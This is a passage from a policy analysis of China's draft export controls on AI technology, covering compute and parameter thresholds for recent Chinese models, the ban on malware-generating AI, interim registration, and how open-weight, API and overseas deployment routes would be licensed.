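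For a general model trained mostly on public text, this entry probably matters less than the 2-trillion limit. But a large lab can't easily prove what is in tens of trillions of tokens. Whoever signs the export papers will have to rely on the engineers' account of the data, and outsiders will have no way to check it.

### How three recent models would fare

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. With the usual estimate of training compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, the number of tokens it would need to reach the compute limit is:

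10²⁶ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or about 160 trillion

Moonshot is very unlikely to have used that many. Thirty trillion tokens would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch's estimate for the largest Chinese runs. The formula leaves out some reinforcement learning, which Moonshot expanded a lot for this model, but the omitted work would have had to use about four times as much compute as the original training to bring the total to 10²⁶. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take over nine months to perform that many operations.

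The table applies the same formula to Alibaba's and Z.ai's latest models. GLM-5.4's 40 billion active parameters are an assumption.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | At least 2 trillion parameters? | Probable status under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 160 trillion | Yes | Restricted until Moonshot published it, now exempt |
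| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 235 trillion | Yes | Restricted |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 40 billion (assumed) | 420 trillion | No | Free to export, unless it ranks in a top ten |

Kimi K3.1 Pro also meets the ranking test, because it led Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October. Whether GLM-5.4 is restricted depends entirely on that test. Z.ai says the model matches others three or four times its size, and one good result in a specialised ranking could make it a restricted technology. Its status could change from month to month as other models overtake it.

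The smaller models that Alibaba publishes are far below the size limit, so most could still be exported without a licence. But the rule would cover more flagship models over time. Z.ai plans about 3 trillion parameters for GLM-5.5, and Alibaba said in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. If it doesn't raise the size limit as models grow, ordinary models will eventually need licences too.

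### The ban on attack code

One of the prohibited entries covers AI that generates malicious code and mutates it, or rewrites it so that security software no longer recognises it. According to the English version of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry explained that such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, or fall into the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that the prohibited list also includes AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work.

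AI that helps people find software flaws, which defenders need too, goes on the restricted list if it meets certain conditions.

How the ban applies to a general model is much less clear. Kimi K3.1 Pro can build working exploits for most of the flaws in Moonshot's own test, and a model with that ability can probably write malware too. If officials counted every such model as attack-code technology, no lab could legally publish a strong coding model. An automatic licence would not help, because China does not license prohibited exports.

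A narrower reading is more plausible. JT&N thinks a system's classification may depend on whether it serves mainly or only a sensitive purpose, and a coding assistant serves many ordinary ones. The ministry also says the vast majority of AI technology will remain free to export, which would be hard to reconcile with a ban on most good coding models. But a lab's lawyers can't be sure of the narrower reading until officials apply the entry to a real model. In the meantime, filtering hacking material out of the training data gives a lab something to show the ministry. Moonshot's filtering could serve this purpose despite its small effect.

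### Registration before the rules are final

The licensing rules are still proposals, but since 16 October companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies on a ministry website beforehand. This requirement applies until the revised catalogue comes into force, and it also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must give the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose and the expected price.

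MOFCOM requires registration in four situations: when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, when it licenses a domestic technology for use abroad, when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology's owner, and when the ministry asks for it. A foreign takeover like Meta's purchase of Manus would now fall under the third. Lawyers had been unsure about such deals. According to *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a legal guide on Mondaq, some local commerce departments treated share purchases as possible technology exports and others did not.

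Companies have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. Registering is different from getting a licence, and the announcement contains no waiting period or approval step. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The ministry has had little data until now. The legal guide reports that companies rarely applied for licences even for technologies on the restricted list, although the entry on recommendation algorithms could cover software that many internet companies use.

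The ordinary licensing procedure assumes a contract with a known buyer, so the registration form suits open release better. On the form, exporters can describe exports they make without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-sourcing and to sharing code within a company group.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, as IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported. The whole process took at most six days. This is the best evidence so far that the new duty does not delay releases, but Yuyuan Tantian is an account with an interest in calming the industry, and its published remarks do not identify the models. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters at the time, so it may have registered because of a ranking or some other listed technology, or just to be safe.

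Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, since it was clearly over the size limit and Moonshot announced it two days after Yuyuan Tantian's article. Moonshot had published the weights by 5 November. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered the release, but the new registration duty evidently did not prevent it.

### Four ways for a model to leave China

Once the final rules take effect, the ministry will treat a restricted model according to how it reaches foreign users. The test is whether the technology itself moves from China to another country.

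| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app or website run from China | No licence |
| The developer's own cloud or data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| A foreign customer's or another company's data centre | Ordinary licence |
| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| Using weights that are already public | No licence |

**API access.** A foreign customer who sends questions to a model in China gets answers but never holds the weights, so the ministry does not count this as exporting the model. It also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a phone or laptop, but has not said how light they must be. JT&N warns that the exemption would not cover technical documents or model files that a company hands over along with the service. The ministry's answer mentions only restricted models and gives no such assurance for a model on the prohibited list, such as one trained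 on core data.

**Deployment abroad.** Copying a restricted model to a server in another country counts as exporting the technology, even if the developer keeps full ownership and control. The developer can get an automatic licence for its own overseas cloud, or for similar cases where the risk is "relatively controllable". Alibaba Cloud's data centres abroad should qualify. Rented servers might not, because officials could decide that they are not the lab's own cloud. Moonshot relies on rented computers, and for a large foreign data centre with American chips it might need permission from both the American and Chinese governments.

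A developer that delivers the weights to a customer who runs them independently will probably need an ordinary licence. Official reviews could take up to nine weeks, and negotiations would add to that, so completing such a sale could take much of the time that the model is the developer's flagship.

Publishing a model's weights for anyone in the world to download is also an export, and the ministry includes open-sourcing among the cases that qualify for an automatic licence. New weights need a licence even if they come from a model that is already public. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, but its weights are new and K3's release did not include them.

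**Weights already public.** The draft exempts AI technology that has entered the "public domain" through open-source release or academic papers. The term presumably means publicly available here, not free of copyright, since even permissively licensed models have owners. Foreign companies and Moonshot's own customers abroad can therefore keep using or hosting Kimi K3 without a Chinese licence. Moonshot could still need a licence to give a hosting company its private software for running K3 faster, because that software isn't public.

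It is unclear whether models with restrictive licences count as open source, because the ministry did not define the term in the announcement or in its answers. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have licences that limit large hosting companies, and purists would not call either open source. Officials will probably ignore the distinction, as most people in the industry do, but a company could ask for confirmation before relying on that.

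Under the four routes, it would be easier to release a model to everyone than to sell it to one company. For example, Alibaba would have to apply for an ordinary licence to sell a German carmaker a private copy of Qwen4-Max to run in its own data centre. If Alibaba published the weights instead, it would need only an automatic licence, and the carmaker could download them the same day.

This makes more sense if the ministries mainly want to keep foreigners from gaining exclusive control of Chinese technology, as in the TikTok and Manus cases. ChinaTalk counts the model entry among the controls that mostly protect intellectual property, and the ban on attack code among those that protect state security. But a ministry that wanted to protect know-how for its own sake would be unlikely to make publishing the easiest way to export it. On this point, the ministries seem to have put spreading Chinese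 models abroad ahead of protecting know-how.

### Whether an automatic licence can be refused

The ministry promises that exports under an automatic licence can "basically" leave the country as soon as companies declare them. The word "basically" in the Chinese text leaves room for exceptions, but the English version in Global Times omits it.

Chinese trade law has long used automatic licences for some freely traded goods whose volume the government wants to monitor. Officials must grant one to anyone who applies properly. If AI licences worked the same way, publishing the weights of a restricted model would require a form and perhaps a few days' wait. Labs could easily fit that into their schedules, since Moonshot and Alibaba already left 9 to 12 days between launching a model and releasing its weights in 2026.

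But here the ministry would be applying the term to restricted technology, which officials can normally keep in China. A lab could argue that "automatic" means guaranteed, and the ministry could reply that it offered only faster processing. JT&N advises companies not to treat the simplified procedures as exemptions, because their terms depend on the final catalogue and its accompanying rules.

The answer may matter little for a model that alarms officials, because they could block it in several ways. They could place it under a prohibited entry, for which no licence is available. According to Mondaq's guide for equipment exporters, Article 20 of the revised Foreign Trade Law also lets the Commerce Ministry temporarily ban or restrict a technology outside the catalogue, with the State Council's approval. An informal phone call to the company would probably also be enough to stop a release.

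Whether officials must grant the licence matters more for models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which worry some people but fall short of an emergency. If they must, Moonshot can announce a release date for the weights and keep to it. If they can refuse or ask for more documents, Moonshot can only guess at the date, and a lab may prefer not to announce one. Because licence decisions are not normally public, outsiders would struggle to tell a refusal from a company's own decision to keep its model closed.

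### Whether the rule favours API-only launches

On paper, the draft gives labs a reason to offer a restricted model through an API instead of publishing its weights. A lab that offers the model only through an API in China needs no licence and doesn't risk being refused one. It can also be less careful about the ranking test and the line between a coding model and an attack tool. A lab that publishes weights has to classify the model correctly, and it can be prosecuted for exporting without a required licence. A cautious legal department will prefer the API, at least for the first weeks after a launch.

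The size of this advantage depends on how quickly and reliably officials grant the automatic licence. If it takes a few days and they always grant it, the extra burden of publishing is tiny compared with the revenue and reputation at stake. A delay of some months would postpone the benefits of openness, but also the sales a lab loses to other hosts, so it would affect the decision less than one might expect. A real chance of refusal would matter more, because a lab might promise its users open weights and then be unable to release them.

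The rule would give some labs a reason to publish their weights. An API run from China needs chips in China, and those are scarce. Moonshot ran short of capacity within days of launching K3. To run a closed restricted model abroad, it would have to rent machines, which might not count as its own cloud, or apply for an ordinary licence to put the model on another company's servers. Once the weights are public, any foreign host can run the model without a Chinese licence. Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud, would have a similar reason to publish its next flagship. Alibaba has its own cloud abroad and would gain least from publishing.

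The rule therefore widens an existing difference between the companies by making closed models easier for labs with plenty of their own computers and open models easier for labs that depend on other people's.

So far the launches fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence that the rule caused it. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro during the consultation. Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available through its API on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed. However, Alibaba was selling closed Max models long before the draft, has not cited the rule as a reason, and could have published Qwen4-Max's weights under the interim system by registering the model. A company that feared the final rule had a reason to release its weights early, while registration was enough. ChinaTalk described this incentive in October and expected it to make labs hurry.

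### After the consultation

The ministries took comments by email, fax and letter until 15 November, so outsiders mostly have to guess what the labs asked for. JT&N's analysis appeared on Legal 500, a directory of law firms, on 17 November, but it is based only on documents published by 17 October. There was no public sign of a final text by early December.

Foreign users face more risk over future models than over the ones they already have. Shivam expects uncertainty for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen, mainly over future releases and the terms for running them abroad. Beijing has promised extra help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If the ministry started to delay automatic licences, it could use that promise to favour friendly countries, but only through private transfers, because anyone can download a publicly released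 model.

In the previous revision, the ministries asked for comments on restricting battery-cathode technology in January 2025 and put the final version into force on 15 July, about six months later. At the same pace, the AI rules would take effect in April 2027. GLM-5.5 should come out before then, so Z.ai would probably need only to register the weights. Kimi K4, if it comes out in mid-2027, could be among the first flagship models to need an automatic licence.
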